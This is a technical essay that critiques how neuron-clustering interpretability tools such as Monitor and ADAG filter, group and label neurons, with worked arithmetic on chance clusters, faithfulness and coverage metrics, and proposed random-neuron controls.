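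Arora and colleagues traced how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and sorted 23 neurons by hand into six groups. "Capital" and "state" had six neurons each, "say a capital" had four, "say Austin" had three, and "Dallas" and "Texas" had two each. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" neurons, Llama named the capitals of other states, but steering the "state" neurons did not change its top answer. A three-neuron minimum would display the "state" group and hide the "Texas" group, although Texas is the step that connects Dallas to Austin. Monitor might avoid this by putting the Dallas and Texas neurons in one cluster, but then the display would depend on how finely the algorithm divides the descriptions.

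The similarity rating has a comparable weakness. Neurons that work together, such as those for the last digit of a sum, can have very different descriptions. A rating based on meaning would score such a group lower.

### Rules that use the prompt and the answer

Patel and colleagues don't use a separate classifier. GPT-5 mini receives the exclusion rules in the same instructions that explain how to form and name groups. It is also given the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens, so it can judge whether a description is relevant to that prompt, which a general filter on descriptions cannot do. The stated goal is a "cohesive attribution graph" that highlights the meaning of the prompt.

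GPT-5 mini must leave features ungrouped if they concern prepositions, punctuation, capitalization, word fragments or sentence structure. In a final pass, it dissolves any such groups it formed anyway. There are exceptions for prompts about grammar and for words central to the reasoning.

The final pass also drops groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted output. GPT-5 mini is told to keep groups for competing answers, such as the wrong language when the prompt asks for a language, and to lean towards keeping those for close neighbours of the right answer, such as adjacent states. These exceptions keep some of the most useful evidence about why a model might have answered differently.

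Under another rule, GPT-5 mini merges the groups for unwanted meanings of a word into one. If a prompt about note-taking activates features for musical notes, for example, the merged group is called "notes (general)". The reader can see from this label that something else was active but not what it was. On the Dallas prompt, one feature responds to the unwanted financial sense of "capital".

These rules could remove the themes that make an interface like Monitor useful. In the "berry" example, clusters about currency and Indian cities suggested that Llama had interpreted "rs" as rupees. Neither subject is obviously connected to counting letters, so applying the relevance rule strictly would drop both. The rule for unwanted meanings might reduce the currency cluster to something like "rs (general)". When a model misinterprets a question, the features behind the mistake will often look irrelevant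 to someone who understands the question.

### How much is missing

Patel and colleagues counted what their method left out on 100 prompts about capital cities. They ran the method on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and on features from transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate the MLP layers.

| Average per graph | MLP neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
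| Given to GPT-5 mini | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| Placed in a group | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Left ungrouped | 116.0 | 17.8 |
| Share grouped | 21.6% | 60.2% |

Nearly four in five neurons are missing from the groups. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't correspond to a clean concept. The difference between the columns may also come partly from the length of the lists. The researchers kept about 150 neurons per graph so that the number grouped would be similar for both kinds of unit, but a longer list includes lower-ranked units, more of which may be irrelevant.

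These shares count units, so they do not measure how much influence is missing. The 116 ungrouped neurons could have little combined effect, or they could include several of the strongest. The counts also exclude units already dropped in the ranking, which for the transcoder features kept only the first 40% of total influence.

Some omissions affect the explanation. For the prompt about the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph has a group for Vermont but the neuron graph does not. With transcoder features, the method found the intermediate state or country on 97 of the 100 prompts. In two of the other three, the relevant feature was on the list but GPT-5 mini had not put it in a group. This is a good result for the filters, but these prompts have a known intermediate step that is easy to name, so it doesn't show how often the method would lose a step that has no simple name.

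### Coherence that the filters create

Some of the clarity in a panel of related themes would appear whatever the model was doing, yet it can give the impression that the model was thinking about a few definite things. Suppose that ranking leaves 100 neurons. The classifier hides 60, and 25 of the remaining 40 don't fit into any cluster of three or more. The user sees the other 15 in four clusters. Each has a readable description that resembles at least two others, because Monitor has removed all the neurons for which this isn't true.

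Relevance rules create a similar effect. If GPT-5 mini has the answer "Austin" and drops whatever is unrelated to it, the remaining groups will seem to lead to Austin, so their relevance is poor evidence that the method has found the real explanation. The instruction to put borderline features into a plausible existing group can add to this effect.

The main argument for filtering is readability, since even a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, according to Arora and colleagues. People also filter when they work by hand. In the Dallas example, the researchers picked 23 neurons from an automatically traced list of 257 because their descriptions were particularly meaningful. On 15 other graphs, human annotators grouped an average of 34 features, while Patel and colleagues' method grouped 208 when given the full list. An automatic filter at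 least applies the same written rules to every graph.

Patel and colleagues also describe circuit tracing as a tool for generating hypotheses, in which case a filter only has to leave some ideas worth testing. This defence doesn't support conclusions drawn from what doesn't appear. Someone who checks a model's hiring advice for bias and finds no cluster about race or gender has learned very little, since the filter may have removed the relevant neurons for having vague descriptions or coming in a pair.

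### Showing what is hidden

A builder can keep the short list and still tell the user how much is missing. A simple measure is the share of attribution that belongs to the visible clusters:

coverage = total |attribution| of visible neurons / total |attribution| of all neurons

The vertical bars denote absolute values, so neurons with negative attributions, which push against the answer, are not subtracted from those that support it. The denominator has to include neurons that the ranking removed, or coverage will not reflect the largest cut. If the absolute attributions sum to 6 for the visible neurons and 50 for all neurons, coverage is 12%, and the user knows that the themes on the screen represent a small part of what the ranking measured.

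Coverage is not the share of the answer that the clusters explain. An early neuron may act through a later one, in which case both receive credit for the same effect, and a very large number of tiny attributions can inflate the total. A stronger check is the faithfulness test that Arora and colleagues use for circuits. It keeps the chosen neurons at their real values, sets the other neurons to their averages, and measures how much of the model's preference for its answer survives:

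faithfulness = (kept − none) / (full − none)

Here "full" is the preference in the normal model, "none" is the preference with every neuron at its average, and "kept" is the preference with only the chosen neurons left alone. If these are 5, 1 and 2, faithfulness is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 25%. A builder could run this test on the visible clusters, and a low result would mean the hidden neurons matter a lot.

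The interface should also list the strongest hidden neurons, with the reason each was hidden. This would have exposed the neuron for sums ending in 1, because a user who saw its high attribution next to a description about "and" would have had reason to open its exemplars. Some published exclusions are already easy to reverse. Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons that were active in every dataset and at many token positions, and they give the layer and number of each.

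ADAG assigns every neuron that passes the attribution threshold to a cluster, regardless of its description, including neurons with no clear subject. Its diagrams are still selective. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues show only the 50 strongest connections between clusters and omit any cluster without one of those connections, but they include the complete diagram in an appendix.

A builder could test how much coherence the filters create by running them on neurons unrelated to the question, such as random neurons from the same layers, in the same number as the ranked list. If these also produce four tidy clusters, such clusters are not evidence that the tool has found anything about the answer.

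### Choosing which graphs to publish

After the clusters are finished, researchers still have to choose which examples to show. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, and are unusually open about how they chose them. They kept passages where Gemma-2-2B's most likely next token matched the real next word and had a probability of at most 0.8. They excluded passages where the next word was an article, another very common function word or punctuation. Only a few percent of the candidates passed. These filters therefore removed the model's mistakes and most of its purely grammatical predictions before the researchers produced any graphs.

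Another language model, GPT-5.4, then rated every graph from 1 to 10 on five qualities, including hidden intermediate concepts, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. Patel and colleagues used the ratings to pick 10 graphs, reviewed them by hand and presented the two they found interesting.

One of the two graphs is for the passage "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continues with "Fork". The graph has groups about rivers, although the passage doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", and they take the river groups as a sign that it was planning ahead. The river theme fits this continuation, but "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the features might reflect that association without any plan for the rest of the sentence. The other graph is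 for a passage about a film that won an Academy Award for "Best", which the model continues with "Animated". That graph has separate groups for animation, documentaries and movies, which suggests that the model was considering several award categories at once.

The judge rated the labels and a sample of the descriptions but did not examine the exemplars. A wrong label can make an ordinary computation look unexpected, so a search for surprising graphs will also tend to find labelling errors. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 graphs show a surprising mechanism and another 50 look surprising only because a label is wrong. If the judge flags all 60, only one in six of the flagged graphs shows a surprising mechanism. Patel and colleagues' manual review guards against this, and they present the search as a proof of concept. Their two examples show that the search can find graphs worth studying, but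 they were chosen from 1,000 for being interesting, so they don't show how far a reader should trust an ordinary graph from the same method.

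## Grouping neurons by wording or by function

After filtering, the interface groups the remaining neurons. Monitor does this by comparing the wording of their descriptions, while ADAG compares what the neurons do on the prompts under study. The two methods can group the same neurons very differently, and some of the resulting themes may be coincidences.

### How Monitor compares descriptions

Monitor measures how similar two descriptions are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

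cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

Monitor then uses average-linkage hierarchical clustering. Every neuron starts in its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. The similarity of two clusters is the average cosine over all pairs with one member in each. Merging stops when no two clusters meet the similarity threshold, which Transluce set at 0.6.

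Suppose "Bible verses" and "Gospel passages" have a cosine of 0.8, so they merge. A third description, "chapter numbers", has a cosine of 0.45 with "Bible verses" and 0.25 with "Gospel passages". Its average with the pair is 0.35, so it stays out of their cluster. If the user asks about 9.8 and 9.11, the neuron for chapter numbers might be the one that explains the connection to the Bible, but it would not appear in the Bible cluster.

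Grouping neurons by the wording of their descriptions takes little compute and needs no gradients. It also works on a single conversation, and the clusters are usually easy to name because their members have similar descriptions. But it separates neurons that have the same function if their descriptions differ, as with the neurons for the last digit of a sum. It also groups similarly described neurons that have opposite effects, since Monitor's descriptions rarely show whether a neuron supports the answer or works against it.

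### How ADAG compares neurons

Arora and colleagues give each neuron an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers for each prompt. The input attribution list has one entry for each input token, and the output contribution list has one for each of the five most likely next tokens:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution to token j = m × ∂yⱼ/∂m

Here xᵢ is the vector for input token i, m is the neuron's activation and yⱼ is the logit of candidate token j. A 12-token prompt gives a neuron 12 input attributions and five output contributions. The five contributions add up to the single attribution that ADAG uses for ranking. Two neurons with the same total may support different answers, and only the profile preserves that difference.

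The output contributions include effects that pass through later layers and later tokens. This matters most for early neurons. In 100 web documents, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next token was on an earlier token more than half the time. However, the researchers block gradients through the part of attention that decides which tokens to read from, so a neuron that works mainly by redirecting attention will have a small measured contribution.

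To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG computes the cosine of their input attributions and the cosine of their output contributions. It replaces negative values with zero, then takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

Here a and c are the two cosines after this replacement. The similarity is their harmonic mean, or zero if both are zero. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a pair has to match on both sides to get a high similarity. For example, cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18.

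### Three neurons for one question

Suppose a user asks Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and three neurons pass the filters. The table shows invented profiles, with three input tokens and two possible answers to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | "places in Texas" | "Texas cities and counties" | "oil companies" |
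| Input attribution: "capital", "state", "Dallas" | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Output contribution: "Austin", "Texas" | 3, 1 | −1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Neurons A and B have nearly the same subject and respond to nearly the same tokens, but A promotes "Austin" while B suppresses it. The cosine of their output contributions is

(3 × −1 + 1 × 2) / (√10 × √5) = −0.14

ADAG replaces this with zero, which makes their similarity zero. The results for all three pairs are:

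| Pair | Input cosine | Output cosine | Ordinary mean | ADAG similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.99 | −0.14 | 0.42 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| B and C | 0.91 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |

Monitor would probably put A and B in a cluster about Texas and leave C out. ADAG would group A with C, despite C's description. The difference matters when someone tests a cluster by silencing its neurons. By these estimates, silencing A and C would lower the logit for "Austin" by 5, but silencing A and B would lower it by only 2, because the effects of A and B partly cancel. If B's contribution to "Austin" were −3, silencing A and B would leave the logit unchanged. The user might then conclude that the Texas neurons had nothing to do with the answer, even though both had a large effect on it.

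Real models have many such neurons. Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on a set of questions about state capitals and asked for 64 clusters. Its summarizer wraps a label in "not[...]" if the cluster mainly suppresses tokens, and 17 of the 64 labels have this marker. The labels include "capital cities" and "not[capital cities]", as well as "Hawaii Honolulu" and "not[Honolulu]". An interface that grouped clusters by topic could easily merge these pairs.

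Better descriptions can reduce this problem without changing the method. Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini to group features and instruct it never to merge a group that suppresses a concept with a group for the concept itself. This works only if the descriptions mention the suppression. They also instruct it to separate features that represent a concept from those that lead the model to output it next.

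Another method groups units by the contexts in which they fire, without using descriptions or output effects. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) do this in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. They collect the tokens on which a feature fires most strongly and the model's internal vectors for those tokens, then weight each vector by the feature's activation. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of vectors into the other. On the Dallas question, their method finds groups similar to ones that people made by hand.

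This avoids errors in the written descriptions but still relies on the strongest activations. It also can't separate features by their effect on the output. If two features fire on the same tokens in the same proportions, the distance between them is zero, even if one promotes the answer and the other suppresses it.

### Averaging over prompts

ADAG works on a set of related prompts and averages the similarity of each pair of neurons over the prompts where both passed the attribution threshold. If they never passed it on the same prompt, their similarity is zero. The average gives no extra weight to pairs with more shared prompts, so two neurons that score 0.9 on their only shared prompt count as more similar than two that average 0.6 over 40 prompts.

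An average can also hide changes in a pair's relationship from prompt to prompt. A pair that scores 0.9 on half of its prompts and 0 on the rest has the same average, 0.45, as a pair that scores 0.45 every time. The first pair may work together on one kind of question and against each other on another. A builder can find such pairs by storing the spread of the scores as well as the average.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, give a reason to expect effects to change from prompt to prompt. They removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B on many prompts and recorded how all the logits changed. Few features had effects in a consistent direction across prompts. Features that the researchers had selected for facts about cities and countries more often had an organized pattern of effects, though usually in several directions.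 Features involved in copying or applying a rule from the prompt mostly had scattered effects.

For example, in one of the copying tasks, the prompt contains a random sequence of words, such as "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged", and later repeats the sequence up to "berry". The model should continue with "enlarged". The right word varies between prompts, so a feature that helps with copying has to promote a different word each time. A list of the words it promotes would look random, even though its function is the same on every prompt.

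ADAG handles this case fairly well because it compares two neurons on the same prompt before averaging. Two copying neurons can therefore match on every prompt even though the word they promote keeps changing. Averaging each neuron's effects over prompts before comparing them could miss the match. Hoang and colleagues studied features rather than neurons, but the same caution applies to any cluster whose theme comes from a few prompts. Monitor's users usually look at one conversation, so a functional grouping would rest on a single profile per neuron, and users couldn't tell whether the neurons would still work together on the next question.

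### From pairs to clusters

The averages form a table S with a row and a column for every neuron. ADAG divides it into clusters with a method called spectral clustering, which treats the table as a network in which more similar neurons have stronger links. It computes the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that contains each neuron's total similarity to all the neurons. The D terms normalize the links, which makes it less likely that the algorithm will cut off a few weakly connected neurons and leave everything else in one huge cluster.

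The k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron k coordinates. Neurons that are strongly linked, directly or through other neurons, tend to get similar coordinates. ADAG then runs k-means on these coordinates. This algorithm places k centres, then alternates between assigning each neuron to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average position of its neurons, until the groups stop changing.

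The researchers choose the number of clusters, k, by hand. They used 64 for the questions about capitals, 20 for a set of prompts that lead Llama to give dangerous medical advice, and 256 for addition problems. ADAG returns k clusters whether or not the neurons fall into that many natural groups. Monitor's similarity threshold lets the number vary, but someone still had to choose the threshold. In either system, a user can repeat the grouping with a slightly different setting, and a theme that disappears is less credible.

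### How distinct ADAG's clusters are

Arora and colleagues compared several clustering methods on the questions about capitals, using three measures. Balance is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean, so lower is better. The silhouette score compares a neuron's average distance from its own cluster with its average distance from the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (other − own) / larger of the two

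The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the neuron is about equally close to both clusters. The last measure is the share of neuron pairs in the same cluster whose output contributions have opposite signs for every candidate token.

| Method, with 16 clusters | Balance | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG (harmonic mean) | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.1% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero | 0.25 | −0.10 | 1.3% |
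| ADAG without normalization | 1.91 | 0.09 | 1.3% |
| k-means on the raw profiles | 2.97 | −0.06 | 14.4% |

ADAG does much better than k-means at keeping opposing neurons apart, but some of the difference comes from cluster size. With 16 clusters, k-means has a balance score of 2.97, which is the score it would get if one cluster held more than three-quarters of the neurons and the others shared the rest equally. A cluster that large will contain many opposing pairs regardless of the algorithm. ADAG has the same problem with 64 clusters if the normalization is removed. Its balance score is then 3.05 and its share of opposing pairs is 11.7%, even though it still uses the harmonic mean. With normalization, the figures are 0.39 and 0.0%.

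The measure of opposing pairs is also lenient. Neurons A and B in the Dallas example push "Austin" in opposite directions, but they both promote "Texas", so they would not count. With five candidate tokens, two neurons can have opposite effects on four of them, including the answer, and still not count as opposing. A stricter version would count every pair that has opposite effects on the model's actual answer.

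The silhouette scores are low for every method. A neuron scores 0.07 if, for example, its average distance is 0.93 from its own cluster and 1.00 from the nearest alternative. ADAG's score rises to 0.19 with 64 clusters, and the best score for any method in the comparison is 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, scores below about 0.25 are little evidence of separate groups. The clusters may still be useful, because dividing a continuous range of functions into parts can help. But the boundaries are largely arbitrary, and many neurons could have ended up under a neighbouring label. Users can't see this in an interface that prints only the labels, so it would help to show each neuron's silhouette score and second-best cluster.

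### How many themes appear by chance

With nearly half a million neurons to draw on, three similar descriptions can appear on a list by coincidence. Transluce found that 0.4% of its neuron descriptions are related to the Bible. Suppose that an interface picked 100 neurons at random, without looking at the user's question. The chance of getting at least three Bible neurons, enough for a cluster in Monitor, is 1 minus the chances of getting none, one or two:

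1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.004 × 0.996⁹⁹ − 4,950 × 0.004² × 0.996⁹⁸ ≈ 0.8%

A user who sees a Bible cluster might therefore think it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the Bible is only one of many possible themes, and the user would have found a cluster about gravity or football just as striking. If there are 250 themes and each covers 0.4% of the descriptions, the average number of chance clusters is

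250 × 0.0078 ≈ 1.9

So a list that has nothing to do with the question would produce about two themes on average. At least one would appear on roughly seven prompts in eight. The 0.4% is Transluce's figure, but the 100 neurons and 250 themes are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. It also depends on the minimum cluster size:

| Neurons shown | Chance clusters of 3 or more | Chance clusters of 5 or more |
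|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 11.8 | 0.3 |

A longer list leaves out fewer relevant neurons, but doubling it from 100 to 200 produces about six times as many chance clusters. Raising the minimum cluster size from three to five almost eliminates chance clusters on a list of 100, but it would also hide more of the small real groups. An interface could instead keep the small clusters and mark them as weaker evidence.

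Some themes are more common than others in practice, which raises the expected number of clusters. Suppose that 50 large themes each cover 1% of the descriptions and 250 small themes each cover 0.2%. A random set of 100 neurons then contains about four clusters on average, nearly all from the large themes. A looser similarity threshold has a similar effect because it merges small themes into larger ones. With 100 themes of 1% each, the average is about eight.

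The calculation also assumes that the neurons are independent, which they are not in practice. A token such as "11" may activate several neurons that respond to the same pattern and have similar descriptions. If the 100 neurons came as 50 pairs, with each pair sharing a theme, two pairs with the same theme would be enough for a cluster, and the average number of clusters would rise from about two to about four. If they came in threes, nearly every trio would form a cluster by itself. But if most of the neurons have the same theme, the clusters will be fewer and larger. A builder has to measure how these effects combine in Llama, because they can't be worked out from a formula.

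### A control with random neurons

The test with random neurons suggested earlier for Monitor's filters can also measure how many clusters arise by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for such controls. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

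The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and an uncorrected analysis still linked parts of its activity to whether the reviews were positive. The paper recommends running the whole method on a system that cannot contain the mechanism in question, to see whether it still returns an explanation.

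Giving Llama random weights as a control for Monitor would take a lot of work, because the stored descriptions apply only to the trained model and someone would have to describe all the neurons again. It is much easier to keep the trained model and replace the neurons on the list with random ones. The replacements should match the original neurons by layer and by direction (positive or negative activation), and their descriptions must pass the classifier. The number of neurons left after filtering should also match, because the number of chance clusters rises steeply with the length of the list.

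The replacements then go through the rest of Monitor's steps, with the same thresholds. The builder repeats this with new random neurons, perhaps 99 times, and counts the clusters that would have appeared on the screen each time. A simple comparison is

p = (1 + random lists with at least as many clusters) / (1 + random lists)

Suppose the real list has six clusters, the random lists average two, and four of the 99 random lists have six or more. Then p is 5/100, or 5%, which is some evidence that the question made the neurons' descriptions more alike than chance would. This p-value doesn't show which of the six clusters are coincidences. To judge that, the builder can check how often each theme appears in the random lists and how large its clusters are. If a sports cluster with three neurons appears in 30 of the 99 random lists, the user has little reason to take a similar cluster in the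 real list seriously.

Random lists lack the correlations between neurons that fire together, so they may produce too few chance clusters. A second control can use neurons that Monitor selected for unrelated questions, which keeps many of these correlations. If a theme appears for most questions, it probably has little to do with the user's question.

Counting clusters would be useless for ADAG because the researchers fix the number in advance. The builder could instead compare silhouette scores, for example before and after shuffling the output contributions among the neurons on each prompt. The input attributions would stay in place, so the shuffle would break the connection between what each neuron responds to and what it promotes. If the shuffled neurons also score about 0.07, the original score is no evidence that ADAG has found functional groups.

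No published system of this kind appears to report a control with randomly drawn neurons. Transluce's figure for Bible descriptions helps judge a single theme, but it doesn't give the number of clusters to expect by chance. The closest published test is by Patel and colleagues, who put features from the same graph into random groups, had a language model describe the groups, and found that the random groups scored much worse than the real ones. The scores can therefore distinguish a sensible grouping from a random one. But the features in both cases came from a real prompt, so the test can't show how many sensible-looking groups would appear among features unrelated to the prompt.

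## What the language model adds when it writes the summary

Most users read only the labels, which the summarizer writes from descriptions of the neurons rather than from the neurons themselves. These descriptions usually fit several labels. Which one the summarizer writes depends on its instructions, what else the researchers show it, and what it learned about the subject in training.

### ADAG's instructions

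ADAG averages the attribution profiles of the neurons in a cluster. From this average, language models write one description of the input tokens that activate the cluster and another of the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. The summarizer, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both descriptions for every cluster and writes all the labels in one response. ADAG scores the descriptions with a simulator, but Arora and colleagues report no such score for the labels.

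The prompt tells Claude to give each cluster a distinctive label of one to three words, to be as specific as possible, to mention concrete entities or patterns, and to avoid vague words such as "focus", "response" and "recall". Claude must label every cluster and output nothing else, so it can't mark a label as doubtful or report that a cluster has no clear theme.

These instructions make sense for a diagram of 64 clusters that all concern state capitals, since it would be hard to use if 30 of the labels were "state capitals". But a distinctive label names whatever sets a cluster apart from the others, which may be a small part of what the cluster does. The label can also change when other clusters on the list change, even if its own cluster stays the same.

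A short label also hides problems in the descriptions from users who see only the label. Claude labelled cluster 57 "North Carolina". The description of the cluster's input begins with the nonsense word "mustacheardownloader". According to the description of its output, the cluster promotes "North" in questions about Charlotte, Wilmington and Fargo, where North Carolina is a plausible answer. But Fargo is in North Dakota, so the cluster may promote "North" regardless of the state.

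The prompt also contains a worked example, in which a cluster responds mainly to Dallas, promotes "Texas" and Texan cities, and gets the label "Texas". When Arora and colleagues then use ADAG on a question about Dallas, one cluster gets the label "Dallas Texas". The label may well be right, but the example could have encouraged it. Taking worked examples from a subject unrelated to the test would avoid this doubt.

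### Three phases of grouping and naming

Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini for every step, and their instructions are much longer. The model first uses the descriptions of the 50 most influential features to sort them into groups, and names each group. It then goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding most of them to existing groups or leaving them ungrouped, and rarely starting a new group. Finally, it merges or drops groups, moves misplaced features and rewrites unclear names. The whole process costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of 585.

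The names from the first phase influence all the later phases. GPT-5 mini names the first groups after seeing at most 50 features, so in graphs where it eventually groups about 200, it adds at least three-quarters of them later. If a name is slightly wrong for the original members, the later phases can fill the group with features that fit the name.

The instructions for describing single features also remove signs of doubt. GPT-5 mini must write in short fragments with "no hedging", and should include a specific name that recurs in the exemplars even if only a minority contain it. Suppose two of a feature's five exemplars mention Houston and the other three mention other cities. A cautious description would be "cities, perhaps especially Houston", but these rules favour "Houston – city names". That description doesn't show the summarizer whether two exemplars mention Houston or all five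 do.

GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and the likely next tokens both when it filters the groups and when it names them. The instructions call for a cohesive graph in which each group "should feel connected to at least one other group". When it renames a group, it must not drop "intermediate reasoning steps" from the name. These instructions encourage it to look for a chain of reasoning. If the question mentions Dallas and the predicted answer is Austin, GPT-5 mini can infer the missing step, Texas, without reading any descriptions.

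Patel and colleagues anticipated this problem. They instruct the summarizer, GPT-5 mini, to take group names from the members' descriptions, not from the prompt or the predicted output. But they also tell it to choose the level of detail that best explains the prompt and output, which it can't do without using them. The explainer was also given the prompt when it wrote the descriptions. If the prompt led the explainer to write "Texas" in a doubtful case, the summarizer can follow the rule and still produce a label that came from the prompt.

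There is some evidence that the descriptions do constrain the names. On the Burlington question, GPT-5 mini named a Vermont group for the transcoder features but not for the neurons. If it had filled in the state from its own knowledge, Vermont should have appeared in both graphs. This is only one question, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5 mini fills in a step on other questions.

### The same descriptions with and without the prompt

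The following example is constructed, and no model produced its labels. Suppose that a group has five features with these descriptions:

- cattle ranching
- oil drilling
- Spanish place names
- high-school football
- hot, dry weather

All five fit Texas, but none of them mentions it, and they fit parts of Oklahoma and New Mexico nearly as well. A summarizer could reasonably write a different label in each of these situations:

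| What the summarizer receives | Plausible label |
|---|---|
| The descriptions alone | "American Southwest" |
| The descriptions, a question about Dallas and the answer "Austin" | "Texas" |
| The descriptions, a question about Tulsa and the answer "Oklahoma City" | "Oklahoma" |
| The descriptions alone, with the option to write "no common theme" | "no common theme" |

The descriptions are the same in every row, so the difference between "Texas" and "Oklahoma" comes entirely from the question and answer. A user who sees "Texas" would probably think the tool had found Texas inside the model.

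Using the prompt may make the labels right more often, because features that are active on a question about Dallas are more likely to concern Texas than features picked at random. A human annotator would take this into account. But the user already knows the question and has probably thought of Texas too. If the label comes from the same reasoning, it adds little to what the user already believed.

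Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose that five out of six groups like this one really do represent the state. With the prompt, the summarizer names the state for 95% of the groups that represent it and 60% of those that don't. Without the prompt, it names the state for 60% and 5%. The chance that a "Texas" label written with the prompt is right is

(5/6 × 0.95) / (5/6 × 0.95 + 1/6 × 0.60) ≈ 89%

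| | With the prompt | Without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right about whether the group represents the state | 86% | 66% |
| Chance that a "Texas" label is right | 89% | 98% |

The summarizer is right more often with the prompt, but its "Texas" labels are weaker evidence. A user who starts 83% sure (five in six) becomes 89% sure after seeing a "Texas" label written with the prompt, and 98% sure after seeing one written without it. The prompt therefore helps when labels only have to make a diagram readable, but it makes them less reliable for showing that the model used a particular idea.

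### Clusters with two names

Arora and colleagues' paper contains some accidental evidence about how stable labels are. In the experiment on dangerous medical advice, the user is in a hurry, has five pills left over and doesn't remember which one to take. Cluster 16, which has 51 neurons, is labeled "urgent medication reminders" in the tables but "medical pronouns" in the main text.

This is very probably the same cluster, because the number is the same and in both places setting the neurons to zero stops the harmful answers. The names of clusters 3 and 9 also match between the text and the tables, so the text may have kept an old label for cluster 16. Even if so, a reader would draw different conclusions from the two labels. "Urgent medication reminders" suggests that the user's hurry matters, while "medical pronouns" suggests something about grammar. Arora and colleagues interpret the cluster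 as supporting instruction-following in general, which isn't in either label.

The state-capital experiment has many more cases. Its appendix names the clusters once in the tables of steering results and again in a table of descriptions. At least 32 of the 34 clusters in the steering tables have a different name in the other table. Some of the differences are trivial, such as "Dallas Texas" and "Texas Dallas", but others are not:

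| Cluster | Steering tables | Table of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | western state capitals | Montana capitals |
| 14 | Huntington state names | West North |
| 36 | Los Angeles California | state tokens |
| 39 | small state names | Delaware Wyoming |
| 51 | not[Warwick geography] | not[factual answers] |

The clusters in the steering tables are almost certainly the same as those in the table of descriptions, and only the labels changed. If the researchers had run the clustering again and obtained different clusters, the different labels would not show that the labels are unstable. But a new run would normally number the clusters differently, and here the numbers match. Cluster 9 concerns Iowa in both, cluster 23 Arkansas, cluster 30 Hawaii and cluster 48 Nevada. All 12 clusters marked "not[...]" in the steering tables also have this mark in the table of descriptions.

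The summarizer may have received different evidence each time. Arora and colleagues say they also provide exemplars unless they specify otherwise, and they don't explain the two sets of names. The tables therefore don't measure how much the summarizer's labels would vary if it received the same evidence twice.

Neither the more distinctive label nor the more general one is always better. Cluster 36 passes the attribution cutoff for the question about California but not for the questions about Texas and Georgia, so "Los Angeles California" is probably more accurate than "state tokens". Cluster 51 passes the cutoff for all three questions, and it is described as suppressing factual answers in general, with an especially strong effect for Rhode Island. The distinctive label "not[Warwick geography]" therefore seems more misleading than "not[factual answers]", because it would make a user wonder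 why a question about Dallas had anything to do with a city in Rhode Island.

### Naming groups that have no theme

A summarizer's tendency to invent themes is easiest to measure on groups that have no theme. Biologists have run this test on lists of genes. Their experiments often produce a list of genes that are active together, and they want to know what biological process the genes share. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, gave such lists to five language models. They asked each model to write an analysis, name the main process and state its confidence from 0 to 1. If it found no main process, it was supposed to write "System of unrelated proteins" with a confidence of 0.

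The researchers tested GPT-4 on 100 real gene sets from a standard database, 100 sets with half of their genes replaced by random ones, and 100 entirely random sets. GPT-4 reported medium or high confidence in 98% of its analyses of the real sets. It named a common process for about 13% of the entirely random sets and declined to name one for the rest. The standard statistical method did about as well, with a significant result for 15% of the random sets.

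Other models did worse than GPT-4. Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct named real sets about as well, but they were falsely confident about random ones. Llama 2 was at least as confident about random sets as about real ones. A summarizer that writes good labels for real groups may therefore still write confident labels for meaningless ones, so a builder has to test it on both.

All five models date from 2023, and gene names differ from descriptions of neurons, so the 13% can't be applied directly to ADAG or Monitor. Hu and colleagues' prompt also allowed the models to decline to give a name and required them to write the analysis first, and ADAG's prompt has neither safeguard. The researchers didn't tell the models what experiment the genes came from. A summarizer that is given the user's question has another source of themes, which could raise the error rate.

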